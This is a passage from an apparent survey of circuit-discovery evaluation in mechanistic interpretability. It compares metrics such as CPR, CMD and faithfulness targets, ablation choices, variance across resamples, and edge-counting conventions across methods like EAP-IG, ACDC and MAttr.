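| 1% to 2% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 2% to 50% | 0.048 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| **CMD** | **0.077** | **0.014** | **0.20** | **0.38** |

On the linear axis, B has less than a fifth of A's error. Almost all of A's error comes from circuits with more than 2% of the edges, which fall slightly short of the model and are larger than most people would want to read. On the logarithmic axis, A has less error than B, because sizes from 0.1% to 1% make up a third of the axis.

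This matters for the real results because the best methods have CMDs as small as B's. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and match the model from 5% onwards would score 0.034. A method whose circuits fall 4% short of the model at every size below 100% would score 0.030. EAP-IG's score of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small could come from either pattern, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether EAP-IG found a usable small circuit. A difference of 0.01 between two methods is even less informative.

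A logarithmic axis is better than a linear one for anyone who wants to understand the circuit, because a linear axis wrongly assumes that they are as likely to use a circuit with 75% of the edges as one with 1%. But the logarithm of the size has no lower limit as the size approaches 0, so the logarithmic axis has no natural starting point, and the smallest size tested affects the result. If the axis started at 1% instead of 0.1%, A would score 0.09 and B 0.08, and B would again have the better score.

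### The 2025 shared task

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams submitted eight circuit discovery methods, and the organisers scored them on data the teams couldn't see. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and concluded that the best method seems to depend on which score is used.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in another entry titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03. CPR exceeds 1 only when circuits outperform the model, so this gain means the circuits outperformed it by more.

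Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's edge scores but replaced greedy selection with an integer linear program, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The program was much better at maximising that total, but its circuits were only slightly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores don't measure an edge's importance well enough, which seems right, since a better search can't help much if it maximises the wrong quantity.

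They also tried discarding edges whose scores changed sign between random resamples of the data. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, this filter improved one area, raising CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 on the validation data, but worsened the other, raising CMD from 0.025 to 0.285.

### The 2026 scores

Some later methods modestly improved on the existing ones or matched them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaced the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, a modified way of passing credit backwards through the network. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduced another method, with CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

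*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger jump in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 on MIB's leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. Its method, MAttr, learns one score for each component. At every training step, it picks a random size $k$, softly ablates everything outside the top $k$ components, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. This trains a single ranking to work at every size, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

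On validation data for IOI in GPT-2 small, MAttr's edge circuits have a CPR of 10.59. This means that, averaged over the linear axis, they move the logit difference more than ten times as far from the ablated model's value as the full model does. MAttr is trained to maximise the logit difference averaged over sizes drawn uniformly from the linear axis, which is almost the same as maximising CPR. So the high CPR shows that the training worked, but not that the circuits behave like the model.

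Arora and colleagues are open about this. They list two flaws in CPR, namely that $f$ has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the area, and note that a random ordering earns about 0.25 just from the last interval. They add a score called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer to the paired prompt's answer, averaged over a logarithmic axis. Outperforming the model earns no extra credit once the circuit prefers the right answer. These are averages for edge circuits over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, again on validation data:

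| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, one target sparsity | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| MAttr, sizes drawn uniformly | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MAttr, sizes drawn log-uniformly | 6.29 | 0.92 |

EAP-IG has less than a quarter of MAttr's CPR but is more compact. When Arora and colleagues trained MAttr with circuit sizes drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that small circuits were sampled more often, its CPR fell slightly and its compactness rose almost to EAP-IG's level. Edge Pruning's compactness is low partly because the test ranks edges at every size by the masks from one run at one target sparsity.

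Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, rescored MAttr's released node circuits and found that most of its lead on CPR came from circuits outperforming the model. They subtracted each CMD from 1 and summed the results over the twelve combinations, which gave 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner. These totals imply average CMDs of 0.92 and 0.24. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues report for random edges, even though MAttr leads the same benchmark on CPR.

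MAttr's circuits can still be useful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which replaces any $f$ above 1 with 1 and averages over a logarithmic axis. On MIB, MAttr has a higher CRS for faithfulness than JuntaLearner because its curve rises at smaller circuit sizes. CMD penalises MAttr for its curve at larger sizes, which a reader of circuits may not care about.

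They also found a real case like that of methods A and B, on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One curve shows recovery of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the attention heads, then rises above 1. The late curve scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06), while the early curve scores better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

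CRS also puts method A ahead of method B, by 0.78 to 0.61. But because of the cap, a circuit with $f = 3$ counts as much as one with $f = 1$, so CRS can't show whether a circuit behaves like the model or merely does the task. CMD on a logarithmic axis would penalise values of $f$ above 1 and still give weight to small circuits. Researchers could do better still by publishing $f$ at all ten sizes, which would take one extra table and let readers apply their own weighting.

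### A good area does not make a circuit minimal

Mueller and colleagues point out that earlier minimality tests, such as the one for the IOI circuit, require analysing the circuit by hand. The area is more general, but they concede in a footnote that it is useful mainly for relative comparison and not as an absolute measure. This concession deserves more prominence, because even circuits full of unneeded parts can get a perfect score.

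To get a perfect CMD of 0, a method has to return circuits with unneeded edges, because it must match the model at all ten sizes. In GPT-2 small, it would have to return a faithful circuit of about 32 edges and another of about 16,200. If the circuits are nested, the larger one could lose more than 16,000 edges and still be faithful, but CMD doesn't penalise it for any of them. The 32-edge circuit may also contain unneeded edges, since the benchmark tests nothing smaller.

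A lower CMD therefore means only that a method's circuits are closer to the model on average, and large circuits dominate that average. To find out whether a particular edge belongs in a circuit, a researcher needs a test that removes the edge or a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit to do IOI, and measured each method's AUC for recovering the true edges. EAP-IG, which had the best average CMD, had an AUC of 0.71. EAP with mean ablation had an AUC of 0.78, although its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.28, about nine times EAP-IG's. Exact edge patching had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, but its AUC on the known circuit was 0.28, below the random control's 0.44.

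## Whether one point on the curve can stand for a method

The area under the curve depends on how much weight each size gets. A researcher can avoid choosing weights by setting a target, such as 90% faithfulness, and counting the edges a circuit needs to reach it. But then the ranking can depend on the target, as Elimadi found in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026).

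Elimadi trained two versions of GPT-2 small from the same starting point, on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard version learned ordinary next-token prediction. For the robust version, half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, in which a ten-step search shifted each token's embedding slightly to make the model's predictions worse. Both versions chose the right name in over 99% of IOI sentences, so a difference between their circuits is unlikely to reflect a difference in how well they perform the task.

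Elimadi then used EAP-IG on 200 sentences to find circuits of sixteen sizes in each model and recorded the first size at which faithfulness reached each target. The last column gives the area under the whole curve, with size on a logarithmic axis.

| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.60 |

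From the same data, one could report that adversarial training makes circuits larger, leaves their size unchanged, or makes them eight times smaller. These are the faithfulness values behind the table, for circuits of 256 edges and above:

| Edges | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

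The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, where faithfulness rises by only 0.04 over three doublings in size. An error of 0.01 in faithfulness there changes the size needed to reach a target by about 70%, compared with less than 2% between 256 and 512 edges, where the curve is steep. The fourfold difference in size at 90% therefore depends on very small differences in faithfulness. Both models need 1,000 edges to reach a target of 87%, but at 91% the ratio is eight. The difference looks much smaller at a fixed size of 4,000 edges, where the two models score 0.90 and 0.92.

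The robust model's curve also dips, from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000, so it meets the 95% target and then falls below it. If we require every larger circuit to meet the target too, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

The standard model's larger area comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, none of which reaches 85%. About two thirds of its lead comes from circuits of up to 128 edges. Almost all of these smaller circuits have negative faithfulness, which means they favour the wrong name more strongly than the model does with every edge corrupted. If the axis started at 512 edges instead of one, the robust model would have the larger area.

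Elimadi counts a subgraph as a circuit only at targets of 85% or above and bases the paper's claim on the higher targets. The direction of that claim seems right, because all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95%, as did a robust model trained on a second corpus. The standard model's advantage at 70% is less certain, because one of the four robust models tied with it and the order reversed on the second corpus. Elimadi ran each search once on one set of sentences, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

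A claim that something "gives smaller circuits" is therefore incomplete unless it states a target. This applies to discovery methods as well as training methods, because their curves cross too. For example, the method in *IBCircuit* (2026) did better than competing methods at selecting edges on IOI and Greater-Than, but worse at selecting nodes for circuits with more than 90 nodes.

### Choosing one threshold from the frontier

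Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits to copy rare words and common ones. They needed a single point for each model so that they could compare circuits found on different data. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixed all four in proportion to their frequency.

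They had no reference circuit for this task, so they chose ACDC's threshold by size and faithfulness. For each model, they ran ACDC on the control condition with eleven thresholds between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. They kept only the results on the frontier of size and KL divergence, then looked for circuits that retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5, and fell within an expected range of sizes. A human reviewer picked one threshold per model from the remaining ones. The chosen circuits ranged from 2.6% of the edges in the largest model to 32.9% in the smallest.

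Another reviewer might have picked a different threshold, and the circuit's size would have changed a lot. In the largest model, the chosen threshold gave 2,097 edges, while the thresholds on either side gave 1,197 and 3,770. But the choice hardly affected the answer to Makou and colleagues' main question, whether a circuit found on one kind of word also works on others. They measured the control circuit's accuracy on the four frequency bands relative to its accuracy on control prompts, and the neighbouring thresholds changed this ratio by at most 5.5 percentage points.

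They then used the same threshold for every condition and ran ACDC on three separate samples of words in each, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit was more accurate than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This test is easy to pass, because edges drawn at random from the whole model rarely form a route from input to output. Removing the circuit is a harder test. Without it, the model got every prompt wrong in 69 of the 75 cases, and at most one of 225 prompts right in the other six.

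ACDC found somewhat different edges for different bands, but edges it found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeated searches on the same band also produced different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

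### Why EAP-IG did badly at ACDC's size

As a check, Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG and kept as many edges as ACDC had. In the four models with 160 million parameters or more, EAP-IG's circuits retained 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's retained 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC had kept to retain even half the accuracy. This is surprising because EAP-IG has the best average area score on MIB.

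The range of sizes is part of the explanation. In the three largest models, EAP-IG reached half of the model's accuracy only with 14% to 27% of all edges. Smaller circuits have little effect on CMD because MIB's size axis is linear. But the range can't explain everything. A method that recovered nothing up to 10% of the edges and everything from 20% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.15, but EAP-IG averages 0.07. So EAP-IG must find better small circuits on MIB's tasks than it did for copying.

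The measures also differ. MIB uses the logit difference between two answers, while Makou and colleagues counted a prompt as correct only if the target was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A circuit could do well on the first measure and fail on the second.

Disconnected edges probably also made EAP-IG look worse. Makou and colleagues kept the top-scoring edges without checking that they formed a connected circuit, which they mention as a limitation. When Elimadi replaced this kind of selection with one that keeps the circuit connected, EAP-IG's area on IOI rose by 0.81, three times the gap between the standard and robust models. Makou and colleagues didn't try connected selection, so we can't tell how much of EAP-IG's deficit it would remove.

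The comparison also used a circuit size chosen for ACDC. The threshold had to give ACDC at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the control condition, so ACDC was bound to do well at that size, while the choice didn't depend on EAP-IG's performance. Even so, in the largest model EAP-IG reached an accuracy of only 0.60 with five times as many edges as ACDC, which reached 0.88. ACDC is clearly better at finding small circuits for this task under this measure, but the result doesn't justify a general ranking of the two methods, and Makou and colleagues don't offer one.

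### The spread around a point

The circuit behind a point on the curve would usually change with a new sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement.

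On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one. If the two are the same size, each shares about 72% of its edges with the other. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's. Its standard deviation was about 12% of its mean, compared with 34% for overlap, so a point's height on the plot may be more stable than the circuit behind it. But the mean error was 44%, so many of these circuits were poor.

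Circuits found on fresh datasets from the same generator overlapped by 79% on average, more than those found on bootstrap resamples of the old data. This seems odd, but one possible reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, so each search has less information.

The instability comes partly from variation between prompts, not only from EAP-IG's approximations. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each edge on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For plain EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. When many edges have similar average scores, small changes in the data can change which of them are included in the circuit.

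Settings can also change a circuit's size with little effect on its error. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, ablation and averaging. Six gave circuits with an error of 19% or 20%, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28. A single point from one combination would not show that range.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher tried to reduce the variation by scoring edges differently. EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path between the two prompts and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's value. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's value during that step. If $a^k$ is one component of the edge's value after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g^k$ is the gradient there, the scores are

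$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

The two agree if the edge's value changes at a constant rate, but it often doesn't. Suppose a model outputs $a^2 + 0.8\,b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two edges, and both go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way between the prompts, $a = \alpha^2$ and $b = \sqrt{\alpha}$, so $b$ changes early and $a$ late. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 1, and removing $b$ lowers it by 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG scores $a$ at 0.67 and $b$ at 1.07, ranking them in the wrong order. CEAP gives the true effects, 1 and 0.8.

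Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, as in this example, and that EAP-IG does not. The proof doesn't guarantee better circuits in language models, which are more complicated, so they also compared the circuits each method found on four samples of 1,000 prompts each. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, at similar levels of faithfulness, which is a modest improvement.

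They ran this test separately for each sentence template, because different templates can lead to different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups according to template, and the two groups had almost no edges in common. A curve for a mixture of templates therefore depends partly on the mixture.

Curves for individual prompts can be far more erratic than averages. For one agreement sentence, Wu and colleagues found a 31-edge circuit whose faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by only 0.267, while a larger circuit differed by around 80. Such extreme values tend to occur when the full model barely distinguishes between the clean and corrupted prompts, because faithfulness is a ratio. To make these curves easier to interpret, Wu and colleagues record, for each size, the worst value at that size or any larger one.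 The same stricter rule raises the number of edges the robust model needs at 95% from 2,000 to 8,000.

### The same circuit under different ablations

Even with the circuit fixed, its height on the plot depends on how one measures it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
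- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads, which left many connections outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, it recovered close to 150% of the model's logit difference, rather than 87%. Averaging over more reference sentences also raised the score, and they reproduced the 87% with only about four. They suggest that an average over so few sentences still favours particular wrong names.

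Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC, when it used corrupted values, had poorly recovered the known circuits of transformers produced by the compiler Tracr. The reference circuits contained the edges a model needs under zero ablation, which removes even information that all prompts share. Corrupted values preserve that information, so fewer edges are necessary. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted values to define the reference circuits too, and made every method ablate edges, ACDC and both older pruning methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

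They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to work out that a name should come next and then pick the right one, but under mean ablation over IOI-like sentences, it only has to pick the right name. On this view, it makes no sense to look for the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation.

The choice of ablation can also change how methods rank. Zhang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the same four IOI circuits under three ablations: mean ablation, replacement with values from a sentence with three different names, and replacement with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's. A faithfulness of 1 is ideal.

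| Circuit | Mean | Three-name sentence | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Hand-found | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Edge Pruning finds the most faithful circuits when the three-name sentence is used for ablation, but the least faithful under mean ablation. A reader who saw a plot for only one of these ablations could not tell that the ranking depends on the choice.

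Keeping the circuit more loosely can have an even larger effect. Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five of their conditions. They first kept only those edges, then kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher in the second test. A circuit's edge count therefore means little if the test leaves many other edges active.

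### Varying every choice at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how far these choices could change what a company would tell a regulator about its model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Mahale combined different scoring objectives, ablations, corrupted prompts, measures of success, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, only 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

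A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other on whether the behaviour occurs in the early or late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, with many at both extremes. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of size, while the size threshold accounted for only 4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size.

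Mahale found that two circuits agreed on which sentences they got right hardly more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with Makou and colleagues' view that different circuits do the same computation. But about a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was close to guessing, so any agreement between those circuits would be mostly luck. Makou and colleagues also changed only the data, keeping the method, ablation and threshold fixed. Circuits found on different data could plausibly be interchangeable even if circuits found with different ablations are not, because changing the ablation changes the task.

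Mahale's figures probably overstate how much careful researchers would disagree. Over half of the combinations produced no circuit, and 52% of those that did used the same measure of success, rather than the quarter intended. The study also covers only one model and one task.

### The case for a single point

Despite these problems, anyone who wants to explain or edit a behaviour has to work with one circuit. An average over circuits they will never use doesn't help them choose one, and a curve helps only if they decide which point they need.

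A stated target also makes sizes comparable, as when Zhang and colleagues required both Edge Pruning and EAP-IG to reach 85%. Mahale's results support fixing a quantity like this, since comparing circuits of equal size reduced disagreement more than standardising any of the seven choices did. Tracing curves also takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues used about 289 of their 736 GPU-hours on threshold sweeps for one condition.

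These are good reasons to select a circuit at a stated faithfulness target, but weaker ones for ranking methods at that target. Someone who needs 95% faithfulness learns little from a comparison at 85%, as the standard and robust models illustrate. A target also gives a reliable size only where the curve is steep. On a flat stretch, fixing the size and comparing faithfulness works better, because small errors then have little effect on the comparison.

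A single point can still be enough when the conclusion isn't about size. Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits transfer between rare and common words, and they checked that neighbouring points gave the same result. This check takes two extra searches per model, fewer than a whole curve would need.

### What a fair comparison would report

A comparison of methods would be much easier to trust if it included:

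- The faithfulness at every size tested, including values below 0 and above 1. The robust model's dip at 4,000 edges is visible only because Elimadi published these values.
- A target chosen before running the comparison, with the largest size that missed it as well as the first that met it. At 90%, the standard model's true requirement lies between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the robust model's between 512 and 1,000, so the ratio could be anywhere from two to almost eight.
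- The spread over repeated searches on resampled data, for size and faithfulness as well as for the edges themselves. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *CircuitKIT* reports overlap by default in its own studies, but from only three resamples and at one sparsity.
- The full ablation procedure, and ideally results for a second one.
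- Separate data for finding the circuits, choosing among them and reporting the final scores.
- A completeness check, such as removing the circuit or testing it on the model's errors. With mean ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit is 96% faithful but reproduces only 15% of GPT-2 small's errors. Zhang and colleagues added 63 nodes, each a head at one token position, and on new sentences the share of errors reproduced rose from 14% to 75%.

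Zhang and colleagues' own comparison comes closest to this standard. They used a stated target, held-out data, three ablations and a separate score for errors, and gave confidence intervals. But they computed those intervals with the circuits held fixed, so the intervals don't cover the variation from repeating the search on new data. Measuring that variation would take little compute for EAP-IG, but for Edge Pruning a hundred resamples would take about 75 hours for each target sparsity.

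## How the choice of parts and the model's training change circuit size

A circuit's size, whether given as a count or a percentage, doesn't mean much unless we know what the researcher counted. The IOI circuit has 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. When Conmy and colleagues wrote the circuit out as a list of edges, it had 1,041 of them, about 3% of the model's total. The same 26 heads contain around 5.1 million weights, or 6% of the weights in the model's attention and MLP layers.

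### Units of different sizes

In GPT-2 small, an edge from a head to an MLP carries 768 numbers, which the MLP reads through a matrix of about 2.4 million weights. Gao and colleagues use "edge" for a single nonzero weight. Their circuit for closing quotation marks has 9 edges and ACDC's circuit for completing date ranges has 68, but the two counts can't be compared directly because they use different units. Someone who has listed all 68 edges still has to work out what each MLP does with its input, whereas listing the 9 weights leaves very little unexplained.

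In GPT-2 small, each feature learned by a transcoder can read from and write to all 768 channels of the residual stream. Ten features may well be easier to understand than ten neurons, but counting only the features in a circuit leaves out the thousands of others in the transcoder and any error the transcoder makes in imitating the MLP.

Counting conventions can also change a circuit's size when the unit stays the same. Gao and colleagues count an attention head's query and key channels as separate nodes, although a circuit usually needs them in pairs. They later concluded that each pair should have shared one mask. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this choice on transformers that predict the next step of short logical proofs. They ranked several training conditions by the share of nodes in the resulting circuits, and the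 order was the same whether they merged queries and keys or separated them. Relative sizes within one convention can therefore be reliable even when counts from different conventions are not comparable.

### The weighted edge count

MIB has to compare circuits of edges, nodes and neurons, so Mueller and colleagues convert all of them to edges. Their weighted edge count is

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

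where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means one dimension of a node's output. Each edge counts as the fraction of its source node's neurons that the circuit includes, and including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

For example, head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has 76 outgoing edges: 37 to each of the two later layers, one to the MLP in its own layer and one to the final output. Head 0.1 has 409. A circuit with all of head 9.9, a quarter of the neurons of head 0.1, and three single edges from head 5.9 has a size of

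$$76 + \tfrac14 \times 409 + 3 = 181.25,$$

or 0.56% of the model's 32,491 edges.

This conversion assumes that a node's size is the number of places its output goes. Counting the edges that lead into each head would be just as reasonable, but gives very different sizes:

| Head | Outgoing edges | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 409 | 3 |
| 5.9 | 224 | 198 |
| 9.9 | 76 | 354 |
| 11.9 | 2 | 432 |

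The 26 IOI heads have a size of 3,641 edges (11% of the model's edges) if we count outgoing edges, and 7,449 (23%) if we count incoming edges. A circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't include even one whole head from the first layer under Mueller and colleagues' rule.

The rule also treats each neuron as an equal share of its node. A tenth of the neurons in each of ten similar nodes therefore counts the same as one whole node, although a reader would have to interpret ten nodes instead of one. The weighted count is a workable way to compare circuit sizes across methods, but it doesn't measure how hard a circuit is to understand.

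### Separating edges by token position

Most automated methods keep an edge at every token position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes circuits larger and less accurate. If an edge has an EAP score of 100 at one token and −100 at another, the total is 0 and the search discards it. An edge with a large effect at one token can also rank below an edge with small effects at many tokens.

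They measured the cancellation for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once with scores that could cancel across positions and once with absolute scores that could not. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives every component a separate node at each token position. Attention moves information between tokens, so the graph also has edges between positions. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its corrupted version and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient, as EAP does.

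Averaging these scores over prompts requires matching positions, but prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, which they call a schema. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the event span. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over the prompts. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so IOI sentences that begin "Mary and John" need a separate circuit from those that begin "John and Mary".

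A person or a language model can write the schema. Circuits from automatic schemas were about as faithful as those from human schemas if the language model also received a list of the tokens that most affected the model under study. Without this list, the language model put all four digits of the starting year in the Greater-Than task into one span, while the human schema separated the century from the last two digits. Small circuits from the automatic schema were less faithful in this case.

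Haklay and colleagues report that position-aware circuits for Greater-Than matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also found better trade-offs between size and faithfulness for IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

Part of the gain comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary edge applies at every token, so it counts as many edges in a graph that separates positions. The Greater-Than prompts have about twelve tokens, so keeping each edge at only one token could make a circuit up to about twelve times smaller. Any larger reduction must come from choosing better edges. The position-aware graph is also much bigger, averaging 593,000 edges for one form of the IOI task, about 18 times the usual number. The position-aware circuit is better for finding where in the sentence each step happens, but the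 ordinary circuit may give a shorter list of the heads involved.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Another way to get small circuits is to change the model, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. They trained the models on Python code, and after each step they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with nearly all weights nonzero and lowered the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

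They wrote twenty tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations, such as whether a variable calls for a set operation or a string operation. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or removes each node, with a penalty on the number kept. Removed nodes take their average value over the pretraining data. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit's loss on the task was exactly 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuit sizes are comparable across models because every circuit meets the same target. But the target only measures whether the circuit can do the task, so a circuit can meet it without closely matching the model it came from.

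Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because counterfactual ablation made the circuits too small. In the task about variables, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit can pass without the part that copies the name.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense one, across a range of task losses. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the small circuits had not missed most of the mechanism.

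The factor of 16 probably overstates the difference in how many connections the two models need, because the pruning removes nodes rather than individual edges. Suppose each circuit keeps 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them. The dense circuit then has 400 edges, since nearly every weight is nonzero, even if most of them hardly matter. The sparse circuit has at most 100 if each neuron has five nonzero weights. Pruning edges directly, which Gao and colleagues say would be ideal, might remove many more from the dense circuit than from the sparse one. But someone would first have to show that the dense circuit's extra connections don't matter, which is mostly unnecessary in the sparse model because most of those connections don't exist.

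The remaining connections also seem easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single MLP weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. This supports using edge counts as a rough guide within sparse models, but most of their weights still have no short rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what it does.

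### Capability against circuit size

Sparse training involves a trade-off between a model's capability and the size of its circuits, whereas a faithfulness–size curve compares circuits within one model. Gao and colleagues compare whole models by plotting pretraining loss, their measure of capability, against the average size of the circuits that reach a task loss of 0.15.

Making a model sparser without changing its width gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a lower loss. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and there are more possible positions for them. For example, a matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights has ten per row if it has 1,000 rows, but five per row if it has 2,000. Training for longer also lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

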